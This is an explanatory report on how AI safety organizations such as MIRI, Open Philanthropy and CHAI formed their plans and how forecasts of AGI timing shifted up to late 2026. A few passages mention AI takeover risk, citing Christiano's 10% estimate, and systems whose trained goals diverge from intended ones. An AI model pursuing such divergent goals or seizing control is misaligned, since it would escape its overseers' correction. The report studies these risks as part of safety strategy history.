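# How AI safety organizations revised their strategies when AI advanced faster than they had planned for

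## The organizations and their plans before 2018

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford did almost all of the work. They spent $1.75 million between them, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). By 2016, more than 50 organizations had some kind of AI safety programme, and spending had reached perhaps $6.6 million.

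Most of the people involved thought they had decades to do their work. Few expected large language models to lead to powerful AI. These are neural networks that learn to predict text, and developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. By 2023 the most capable general-purpose systems were language models, and the organizations had to work out how much of their planning still made sense.

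### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though definitions vary. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the first overview of the subject by the charity evaluator GiveWell, includes a definition from a survey of researchers: a machine that could do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, preferred the term transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI might do that without matching people at everything, so forecasts of AGI and transformative AI are not interchangeable. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

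Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The standard illustration comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI. In his example, an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, so it converts the Earth into paperclips. GiveWell stressed that the danger in such stories comes from a machine doing exactly what a slightly wrong goal requires, rather than from the machine misunderstanding people.

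In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. Useful timelines attach a probability to a date. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), Open Philanthropy's programme officer for the subject, put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

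A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an organization expects its work to lead to its goal. MIRI (2017) explained its own in a year-end fundraising post, working backwards from the goal. It argued that humanity needs a stable period in which to decide about its long-run future, and that somebody must first end the present period of acute risk. MIRI thought the most likely tool for ending it was a limited AGI that could safely do a few science and engineering tasks. In its view, the builders could make such an AGI safe only if they understood how it worked inside, so researchers had to steer the field early towards designs that people can understand. MIRI's mathematics was meant to help them do that.

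### Four assumptions

Any plan of this sort depends on guesses about four things, and most later changes of strategy trace back to one of these four.

- When AGI comes. A group that expects thirty years can fund doctoral students and wait for them to become professors. With five years, it has to rely mostly on people who already work in the field.
- What technique produces it. Mathematical theory about idealized reasoners is a good investment if developers will still be free to choose a design. If AGI grows out of existing machine learning, it makes more sense to work on the systems that companies already train.
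- Who builds it. The answer could be a company that exists today, a government, or a start-up nobody has heard of yet. Personal relationships with research leaders are valuable only in the first case.
- Who will listen to warnings. AI researchers, executives, officials and the general public each call for a different kind of work, from conference papers to campaigns.

These guesses are connected, so a change in one tends to change the others. For example, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that senior staff had come to think AGI somewhat more likely to arrive before 2035. They reasoned that a shorter wait would leave less time for new developers to appear, which made their relationships with existing developers more important. It would also make AGI more likely to resemble the machine learning of the time, which changed what research was worth doing.

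### The eight organizations

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky decided within about three years that aligning such a machine would be a problem, and the institute changed direction. It took the name MIRI in 2013. At the end of 2016 it was still the largest research group in the field, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. Its stated mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. On the four assumptions, MIRI's staff thought that the date of AGI was very uncertain, and quite possibly after 2035, and that the technique was still open to influence. They expected AGI to come from a careful project that did not yet exist, whose developers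 would take technical advice. To hedge on the technique, they also had a second research agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presents this agenda, which starts from the possibility that AGI will share many qualities with the machine learning systems of the time.

FHI began in 2005 as a three-year project. For its first few years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and it grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). In 2017 its website described its aim as exploring "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future". AI was a large part of that work but never its only focus. Its *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) lists technical AI safety and AI strategy alongside biological risk and "macrostrategy", the study of which considerations matter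 most for humanity's long-run prospects. FHI's plan did not commit it to a particular date or technique, and allowed for either companies or states building AI. The plan depended on scholars listening first, and developers and policymakers later.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grew out of the same concerns but used a different method. Its board members launched it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014, according to Future of Life Institute's *Our history*, and in January 2015 it brought AI developers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists at a conference in Puerto Rico. Volunteers ran it at first, according to Future of Life Institute's *About us*, and it now has more than 20 staff. Its early mission, according to Partnership on AI's *Future of Life Institute* page, was to "catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life". It did this through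 research grants, for which Elon Musk gave $10 million. More than 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million. FLI's plan assumed that mainstream AI researchers were the people to persuade, and that there was time for them to take up safety before AGI came, regardless of who built it or what technique they used.

Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley with seven colleagues there and at Cornell and Michigan. The centre's notice of its launch grant is dated 29 August 2016 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded that the grant was $5,555,550 over five years, and that Russell thought the centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. CHAI's goal, according to its *About* page, is to turn AI research towards "provably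 beneficial systems". One proposed line of work was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. CHAI's plan allowed years for the whole discipline to change how it designs machines, so that whoever eventually built AGI would have learned the safer approach from fellow academics.

Two of the eight organizations were trying to build AGI themselves. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to its launch statement, reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). Fortune (2015) reported that its backers had pledged $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. An early, undated OpenAI mission page gives a staff of 60 and the aim of building safe AGI and spreading its benefits as widely and evenly as possible. AI Impacts estimated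 that only the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 full-time researchers at OpenAI worked specifically on safety at the end of 2016. OpenAI planned to help build AGI, which it expected to require long-term research and fundamental advances, and to get the rest of the field to listen to it by being at the forefront.

DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, probably had three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of them newly arrived. Business Insider reported that the recruits included Viktoriya Krakovna, who had co-founded FLI, Jan Leike, who was also a research associate at FHI, and Pedro Ortega. Leike described the work as finding out how to design or learn a good objective for a machine. By September 2018 the team had a public framework. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced its three parts: specification (giving a system the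 right goal), robustness (keeping it on that goal in unfamiliar conditions) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it while it runs). The team left fewer strategic documents than the non-profits did, but it evidently expected AGI to come from learning systems like DeepMind's own, without committing to a date, and assumed that the engineers who needed to listen were colleagues.

Open Philanthropy began in 2011 as a project within GiveWell and made AI safety a focus area in 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Its grant to CHAI, though spread over five years, was nearly as much as the entire field spent in 2016. Dewey explained Open Philanthropy's aim by contrasting a world where transformative AI arrives by surprise, when hardly anyone has spent a career thinking about it, with one where a mature profession has existed for years and its members have been criticizing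 each other's work. It planned to bring about the second world through field-building, which meant recruiting, training and funding researchers. It thought that transformative AI might well come within 20 years, that companies or governments would build it, that machine learning was the discipline to recruit from, and that academics would listen if somebody funded them.

In 2015, GiveWell had raised a serious objection to spending anything so early. If the largest risks were a couple of decades away, the decisive work might come much later, from people who could see the problem more clearly and would have little use for earlier work. GiveWell answered that a research field takes years to mature and that the risks might arrive sooner than expected.

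80,000 Hours, which Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded in Oxford in 2011, is a small charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers. In mid-2017 it published a guide to working in AI policy and strategy, which the Future of Life Institute's newsletter (2017) picked up. Career advice of this kind implies a plan aimed at talented graduates, which assumes that AGI is far enough off for people to retrain and that laboratories and governments will both matter whatever the technique. Anthropic, which features heavily later in this report, has no plan from this period because former OpenAI employees founded it only in 2021.

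The organizations agreed most closely on the fourth assumption. None of them proposed making the argument to the general public on any significant scale. AI Impacts noted that there was little outreach and attributed this to everyone's fear of framing the issue badly. GiveWell thought it was too early even to advocate regulation.

### What happened in AI

The developments that tested these plans came in roughly this order.

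- March 2016: AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Staff at MIRI were struck that no great conceptual advance lay behind it. Existing techniques had simply met few obstacles when DeepMind scaled them up.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that can write passable paragraphs on most subjects.
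- May 2020: GPT-3 follows, more than a hundred times larger. It can attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public. MIRI credits its success with starting a much wider discussion of extinction risk than had existed before. GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, comes out in March 2023.
- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1, the first of the widely used reasoning models. These learn, through rewards for correct answers, to work through a problem at length before they reply.
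- 2025: Agents become ordinary commercial products, above all for programming. An agent is a model that uses software tools and carries a task through many steps with little supervision.
- December 2026: The strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the leading laboratories' code and do a growing share of their research.

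### The evidence

Most of what outsiders know about the plans comes from the organizations' own posts, annual reviews and histories, which often appear late. For example, MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) came out on 28 November 2018, almost eleven months after that year ended. Someone writing that late knows how things turned out and can easily make a decision look more clear-cut than it was.

According to the history now on its website, MIRI's leaders grew more concerned in 2017 that smarter-than-human AI might arrive "in the relatively near future". MIRI was much more hesitant in its April 2017 post, which reported no consensus among its researchers, a moderately higher probability of AGI before 2035 than a year or two earlier, and a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive before 2035. The two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only the later one would probably imagine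 a sharper and more unanimous change of mind.

The public record is also incomplete. MIRI kept its new research of 2017 private, partly to avoid hastening AGI, and Business Insider could not establish when DeepMind's safety group had formed. The staff numbers above for OpenAI and DeepMind come from conversations and anecdotes, and the spending totals rely partly on a very loose assumption of $300,000 per company researcher. Sandberg, who worked at FHI and wrote its final report after it closed, warns that the report is neither unbiased nor complete. Its quotations of FHI's changing mission link to archived copies of the website, so anyone can check them. The journalist Ough gives an outside account in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

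Statements that an organization published before it knew the outcome deserve more trust than those it published afterwards. MIRI published its predictions of research progress for 2015 and 2016, on a scale from 1 to 5, alongside its own ratings of what it had achieved. On error tolerance, or designs that let people correct a system's mistakes, it had predicted 3 in both years and gave itself 1. On logical uncertainty, or reasoning about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out, it had predicted 3 for 2015 and gave itself 5. MIRI chose these ratings itself, but budget figures are harder to present favourably. In April 2017 it expected to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million that year, and in December it put the figure at about $1.9 million and explained that more researchers had left than it had allowed for. Open Philanthropy also attached a forecast to the CHAI grant, giving a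 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field. The centre's accounts can show whether it met the spending target, but the judgment of its reputation depends on the opinion of Open Philanthropy's own advisers.

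## What the plans assumed about timing, and how forecasts moved

In 2016, an organization estimating when AGI would arrive could use a few surveys, rough calculations about computer hardware, and the opinions of researchers it knew. Open Philanthropy used all three. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed the existing forecasts that year and concluded that people knew "very little" about when AGI would arrive.

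Muehlhauser defined his target more precisely than most forecasters did, as a machine that could match the median paid worker in 95% of American occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. He thought only one survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), had asked suitable people. It questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, including the 100 most cited living AI scientists. Those scientists' median estimates for a machine that could do most human jobs were 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance, and 2070 for a 90% chance.

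Muehlhauser was wary of such answers. He suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a shorter estimate sounds reckless and a longer one sounds overconfident. He also gave little weight to calculations of when computers would match the human brain, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude. His own 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years, and he was confident only that his target was more than ten years away.

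Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, made the forecast that guided its spending. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. He relied on long conversations with three young researchers who were also his friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He gave little weight to surveys because he thought respondents were answering off the cuff and might be ignoring how fast their field was growing.

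These advisers had been listing the kinds of reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. The list was not obviously long. Several items looked as if they might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky concluded that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, might be enough with one to three further breakthroughs of similar importance. He admitted that his advisers were not a representative sample and that readers could not check private conversations.

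### The 2016 survey of researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger survey, sent to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The averaged replies gave a 50% chance of reaching this point within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine.

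The answers depended heavily on the wording. Some respondents were instead asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two answers should be close, but this version gave 122 years for a 50% chance. Half the questions fixed the probability and asked for a date, and the other half did the reverse. The paper's regression implies that people who supplied dates had medians about 29% sooner. The difference by place of study was larger, with respondents who had undergraduate degrees from Asia giving 30 years and those with degrees from North America giving 74.

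The survey's median forecast was a poor basis for a plan because it moved by 77 years when the question changed from tasks to occupations. But the survey also implied a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at everything by 2025, and that figure deserved more attention than it got. The milestone was harder than Karnofsky's, and the date was eleven years earlier.

### What a 10% chance implies

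Karnofsky's forecast gave a single probability for a 20-year period. The simplest assumption is that the chance of transformative AI arriving, *h*, is the same each year. The chance of reaching 2036 without it is then (1 − *h*)^20, which has to equal 0.9, so *h* is about 0.53% a year. The cumulative chance of it arriving by late 2026, ten and a half years after the forecast, is 1 − 0.9^(10.5/20), or about 5%.

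Karnofsky's forecast implied about a one-in-twenty chance of transformative AI by now. His actual estimate could have been higher, since he said "at least" 10%, or lower, if he expected most of the chance to fall in the 2030s. Either way, the forecast allowed for early arrival, so an organization could accept it, prepare only for later dates, and be caught unprepared even if the forecast was sound.

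Forecasts can still be criticized. If transformative AI had arrived by now, someone who gave it a 50% chance in 2016 would deserve more trust afterwards than someone who gave it 5%, because they had assigned ten times the probability to what happened. But one early arrival could not show that 5% had been unreasonable.

### Later rounds of the survey

Researchers repeated the survey several times. The table gives the year by which the combined answers reached each probability. The 2012–13 survey used a weaker definition, covering most professions rather than every task.

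| Survey | Who answered | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | Highly cited AI scientists | 2024 | 2050 |
| 2016, Grace and colleagues | 352 authors from two conferences | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | Authors from two conferences | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 2027 | 2047 |

The last two rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-2 and GPT-3, the 50% date moved by only one year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 that put the date at 2060. Some participants in that survey had also answered in 2016, and their combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date moved 13 years earlier,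 so anyone relying on the average researcher for warning would not have had it until after ChatGPT's release.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' expected date for machines doing everything moved 13 years earlier. Their expected dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The question format also still affected the answers, with a median of 17 years from people who supplied dates and 34 from people who supplied probabilities. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift, but the shift was probably real, because even 34 years was shorter than the combined answer of 37 years in 2022.

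### Cotra's model

Open Philanthropy wanted a better way to forecast AI progress than opinion polls. In 2020 its researcher Ajeya Cotra circulated a draft report estimating when someone could afford enough computing power to train a transformative AI system.

Cotra started with an estimate of the human brain's computing power and used it to guess how large a neural network would have to be. She then made several estimates of how much computation it might take to train a network of that size. One used the amount a brain performs between birth and adulthood. A vastly larger one used everything nervous systems have computed over the course of evolution. Most of the others extrapolated from how the computation needed for training grows as neural networks get bigger. She gave each estimate a weight and forecast the price of computing, improvements in algorithms, and the most anyone would spend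 on a single training run. The probability for a given year was the weighted share of estimates under which someone could afford the training run by then.

Her median estimate was about 2050. The method had the same weakness that had put Muehlhauser off, since nobody knows the brain's computing power very precisely. But it improved on the older calculations by considering how much computation it takes to train a system, not mostly how much it takes to run one.

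In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. One reason was that AI might not need to do every kind of work to be transformative. It could start by automating AI research, much of which is programming, and programming seemed easier to learn with existing methods than most other work.

In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Cotra put the chance at about 15% in 2020 and about 35% in 2022. The estimates of Open Philanthropy's own staff had shifted considerably, while the median in the survey of researchers had barely changed.

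### The swings of 2025 and 2026

Forecasts then began to change within months. At the end of 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that solved about a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Forecasters had mostly expected that score to take at least another year. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, AI takes over programming at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by that year's end.

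By August the case for very short timelines looked weaker. Ryan Greenblatt had thought it plausible that models would by then succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours, but *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that they had not reached that level. The length of task they could manage was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically. Greenblatt called this somewhat faster, but not much faster.

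In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. They later raised this to about 75%. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming, had meanwhile reached late 2029.

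Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder then moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had also become less happy with the task-length measure, because nobody knew what length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up programmers at the leading companies.

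### METR's report

The biggest revision followed *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems. The report examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the investigation, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

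METR used an internal index that combines Anthropic's scores on many tests into one number. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR put the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

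AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The measurement supports a narrower claim, because most of the tests have clear right answers and a lot of useful work does not. Lorica also notes that the ratio of the new pace to the old ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis treats the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

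Outsiders can't settle these doubts because they can't check METR's conclusion. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public version omits its evidence for this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep useful information from competitors. METR's conclusion still matters because its staff saw data that nobody else outside the company had seen.

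Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This figure adds 80% of the 0.9 increase over the old rate, or about 0.7, to the old rate of 1. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

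All of them now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they meant an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They all put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

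This was a large update to make from one noisy measurement. When a model gives a result less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong, but the measurement may also be too high. If the ratio were 1.4 rather than 1.9, the same 80% share would give an AI effect of only about 1.3. However, Lifland and colleagues also used several simple extrapolations, using different data, that gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

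Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, had also become more worried. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He thought the risk of AI taking over in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Karnofsky's 10% implied a constant yearly chance of 0.53%, and that was for transformative AI, a less demanding threshold than superintelligence.

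The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agreed with the direction of these changes but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this kind of acceleration. If he is right, part of the jump in November came from forecasters responding late to evidence that was already available.

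### The case for longer timelines

The best-developed argument against the new dates is about the feedback loop they depend on, in which better AI does more AI research and so leads to still better AI. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this loop can go very far while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a 10–20% chance of such a software-driven explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work was 2040.

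METR's findings don't resolve this disagreement. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), emphasizes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic was still increasing its computing power while METR was measuring its progress, so the measurements can't show how far software would improve on a fixed supply of chips.

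Other sceptics point to their experience of using AI at work. One reader told Patel that he used it all day and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel partly agreed. He had argued for a year and a half that models' weakness at basic learning makes them less productive, and that it was naive to think a model like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. He still expected superintelligence by 2030.

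Past accuracy gives little help in choosing between forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared people's forecasts for 2025 with what happened and found that the two groups did about equally well. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when machines will be able to do most jobs, because they disagree about what high scores imply about that.

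### Whether AGI is early

AGI has not arrived by the definitions the forecasters used. No machine does every task better and more cheaply than people, and none can match the median worker in 95% of occupations. Muehlhauser confidently predicted that AGI would take more than ten years, and he was right. The 20-year period in Karnofsky's forecast ends in 2036.

Some of the precursors came much sooner than researchers expected. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI could solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and the combined answer was 27 years. Three years later, Mowshowitz records in *AI #196* (2026) that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The proof was not entirely the AI's work, but having a human collaborator hardly accounts for a difference of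 24 years.

Other precursors are later than forecast. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in about five and a half years, around the start of 2022. In November 2026, Erdil was still predicting that robots would do this kind of task in 2027.

Researchers may also have been wrong about the order in which jobs would be automated. The 2016 respondents thought it would take 80 to 124 years to automate the job of AI researcher, depending on where they had studied. When the 2023 survey asked which occupations would be among the last to be automated, the most common answer was computing and mathematical jobs. The AI Futures Project expects AI research to be among the first.

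The date of AGI is less useful for planning than it seems. Muehlhauser had pointed out that a machine would probably be far better than people at many jobs by the time it matched them at the last one. An organization that waited for AGI by his definition could act years after AI had transformed the work it cared about most.

### The technique

AI safety organizations could be surprised by when advanced AI arrived or by which technique produced it, and the forecasts of 2016 were mostly about the date. Muehlhauser deliberately asked what machines would be able to do, not how they would do it, because he thought capabilities were easier to predict than methods. This was sensible for a forecaster, but an organization choosing a research programme most needed to know the methods.

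Karnofsky thought the strongest AI systems might be built with deep learning, and the strongest systems of 2026 do use it. But his examples of progress were mainly in image recognition, speech and games, and he didn't single out language models as the route to them. Language models get most of their knowledge through unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data. He had named this as a problem that might prove very difficult and slow the field down.

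The timing of AI progress and the design of the systems were separate surprises. If language models had reached their present abilities in 2045 instead of 2026, the date would have surprised hardly anyone, and Open Philanthropy's doctoral students would have become professors by then, as it had planned. But research meant to steer developers towards some other design would still have focused on the wrong kind of system.

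## How MIRI replaced its research programme and then turned to advocacy

MIRI has replaced its main plan twice since 2016. In 2017 it began a new research programme, which it largely abandoned in 2020, and in 2023 it made policy and communications its top priorities. Each time, its leaders cited the lack of time before AGI as one reason.

### Why the theory had to come first

MIRI set out its first research agenda in 2014 in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an idealized reasoner should think, decide and trust its successors. Textbook theories of rational choice mostly put the reasoner outside the problem, like a chess player looking down at a board. MIRI wanted a precise account of reasoners that are part of the world and smaller than it, as an AI acting in the real world would be. Such an AI may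 have to reason about itself, and some of its parts could work against others.

Logical uncertainty is a representative problem from the agenda. Suppose someone offers a bet on whether the digit of pi at position 10^100 is a 7. Nobody has calculated that digit, and each digit seems to turn up equally often, so 10% is a sensible estimate. But standard probability theory doesn't allow that estimate, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1 and every refutable statement 0. Arithmetic already fixes the digit, so a reasoner could obey the theory only by calculating the digit before betting.

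Writing in 10% as an exception doesn't solve the problem, because mathematical statements depend on each other. If the digit is 7 then it is odd, so "the digit is odd" must be at least as probable as "the digit is 7". A reasoner with limited time needs sensible probabilities before it has discovered most of these connections.

MIRI's answer, published in 2016 as logical induction, treats probabilities as market prices. A contract on a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The traders are computer programs, and a theorem prover gradually settles the contracts. The prices are acceptable if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

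Suppose contracts on "this digit is a 7" keep selling for 20 cents, for one far-off digit after another. A trader who sells every contract collects 20 cents each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents. The trader could repeat this forever, so acceptable prices have to settle at 10 cents. The prices of all ten possible digits must also eventually add up to $1. If they added up to $1.10, a trader could sell the whole set and keep 10 cents whatever the digit was. MIRI found an algorithm that meets the requirement, but it is far too slow for practical use.

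An AI deciding whether to build a smarter successor faces a similar problem. A program's behavior is a mathematical fact, but the AI can't work it all out beforehand. By 2017, most of MIRI's progress on how an AI could trust its successor came from probabilistic methods rather than the proofs MIRI had previously relied on.

MIRI (2018) called the purpose of these results "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI never expected anyone to build AGI directly from them. Yudkowsky compared the situation to planning a Moon landing before anyone had discovered calculus or Newtonian mechanics.

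MIRI thought this understanding had to come before AGI because developers could build AGI without it. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it, and although evolution selected for genes that spread, humans use birth control. A company that reached AGI through large-scale automated trial and error might likewise end up with a system whose goals differed from the ones the company had trained for. MIRI also expected that researchers would have to clear up some confusions before they could start on others, in which case hiring many more people at the last minute wouldn't make up for a late start.

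### Shorter timelines in 2017

In April 2017, MIRI gave several reasons for thinking AGI might be nearer than it had supposed. AI research was attracting more money and talent, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory all had AGI as a stated goal. Groups like these were also showing clearer signs of being profitable. AlphaGo's success with existing techniques had also lowered MIRI's estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs were still needed.

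The AlphaGo evidence has held up best. It suggested that fewer breakthroughs might be needed, whereas money and ambition affect how many people look for them, and scaling existing techniques did take AI a long way. But MIRI described its new probability of AGI before 2035 only as "moderately higher", and without a number nobody can tell how much the forecast changed or how good it was.

MIRI scored its expected research progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Each cell in the table gives MIRI's prediction, followed by its own later rating. The figures come from MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018).

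| Problem | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world one is part of | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Trusting a smarter successor | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Specifying the right values | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

Eight of the fifteen predictions were exactly right, four were too low and three were too high. This is a respectable record, although MIRI graded its own work. The bottom two rows are more worrying, because neither problem ever scored above 2. Most of MIRI's second agenda, which concerned systems resembling the machine learning of the time, fell under those two headings. MIRI was therefore making the least progress on the work that would matter most if AGI developed from existing methods.

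MIRI now considered that possibility more likely because it expected AGI sooner. For the same reason, it expected fewer important new developers to appear before AGI. It therefore aimed its outreach at OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI and Open Philanthropy, having already cut back on outreach to AI researchers in general.

The reasoning about new developers is correct as a comparison, since more companies will enter the field in forty years than in ten. It was less useful as a guide to whom MIRI should talk to. Of the three companies with the strongest models at the end of 2026, two already existed in 2017, but the third, Anthropic, started in 2021 with founders who came from OpenAI. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which also went on to train large models, all began in 2023. Relationships with individual researchers would have kept their value better than relationships with their employers.

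### The private programme

MIRI put its main effort into looking for an alternative to the way developers train neural networks, even though studying those networks was the obvious response if AGI was likely to resemble existing machine learning.

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. They measure the error in the network's output, change each parameter slightly to reduce it, and repeat this a vast number of times. The resulting network may work very well, but nobody designed its internal workings, and they are very hard to understand. MIRI thought that an AGI built this way would be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made such systems much more reliable.

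MIRI said in November 2018 that researchers in its new programme were looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". They wanted a method that would apply as widely as gradient descent but be understandable from the start, even if it was slower or harder to use. Others in the programme tried to make individual parts of thinking transparent, or turned difficult alignment problems into software experiments. The original ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, who was then MIRI's executive director.

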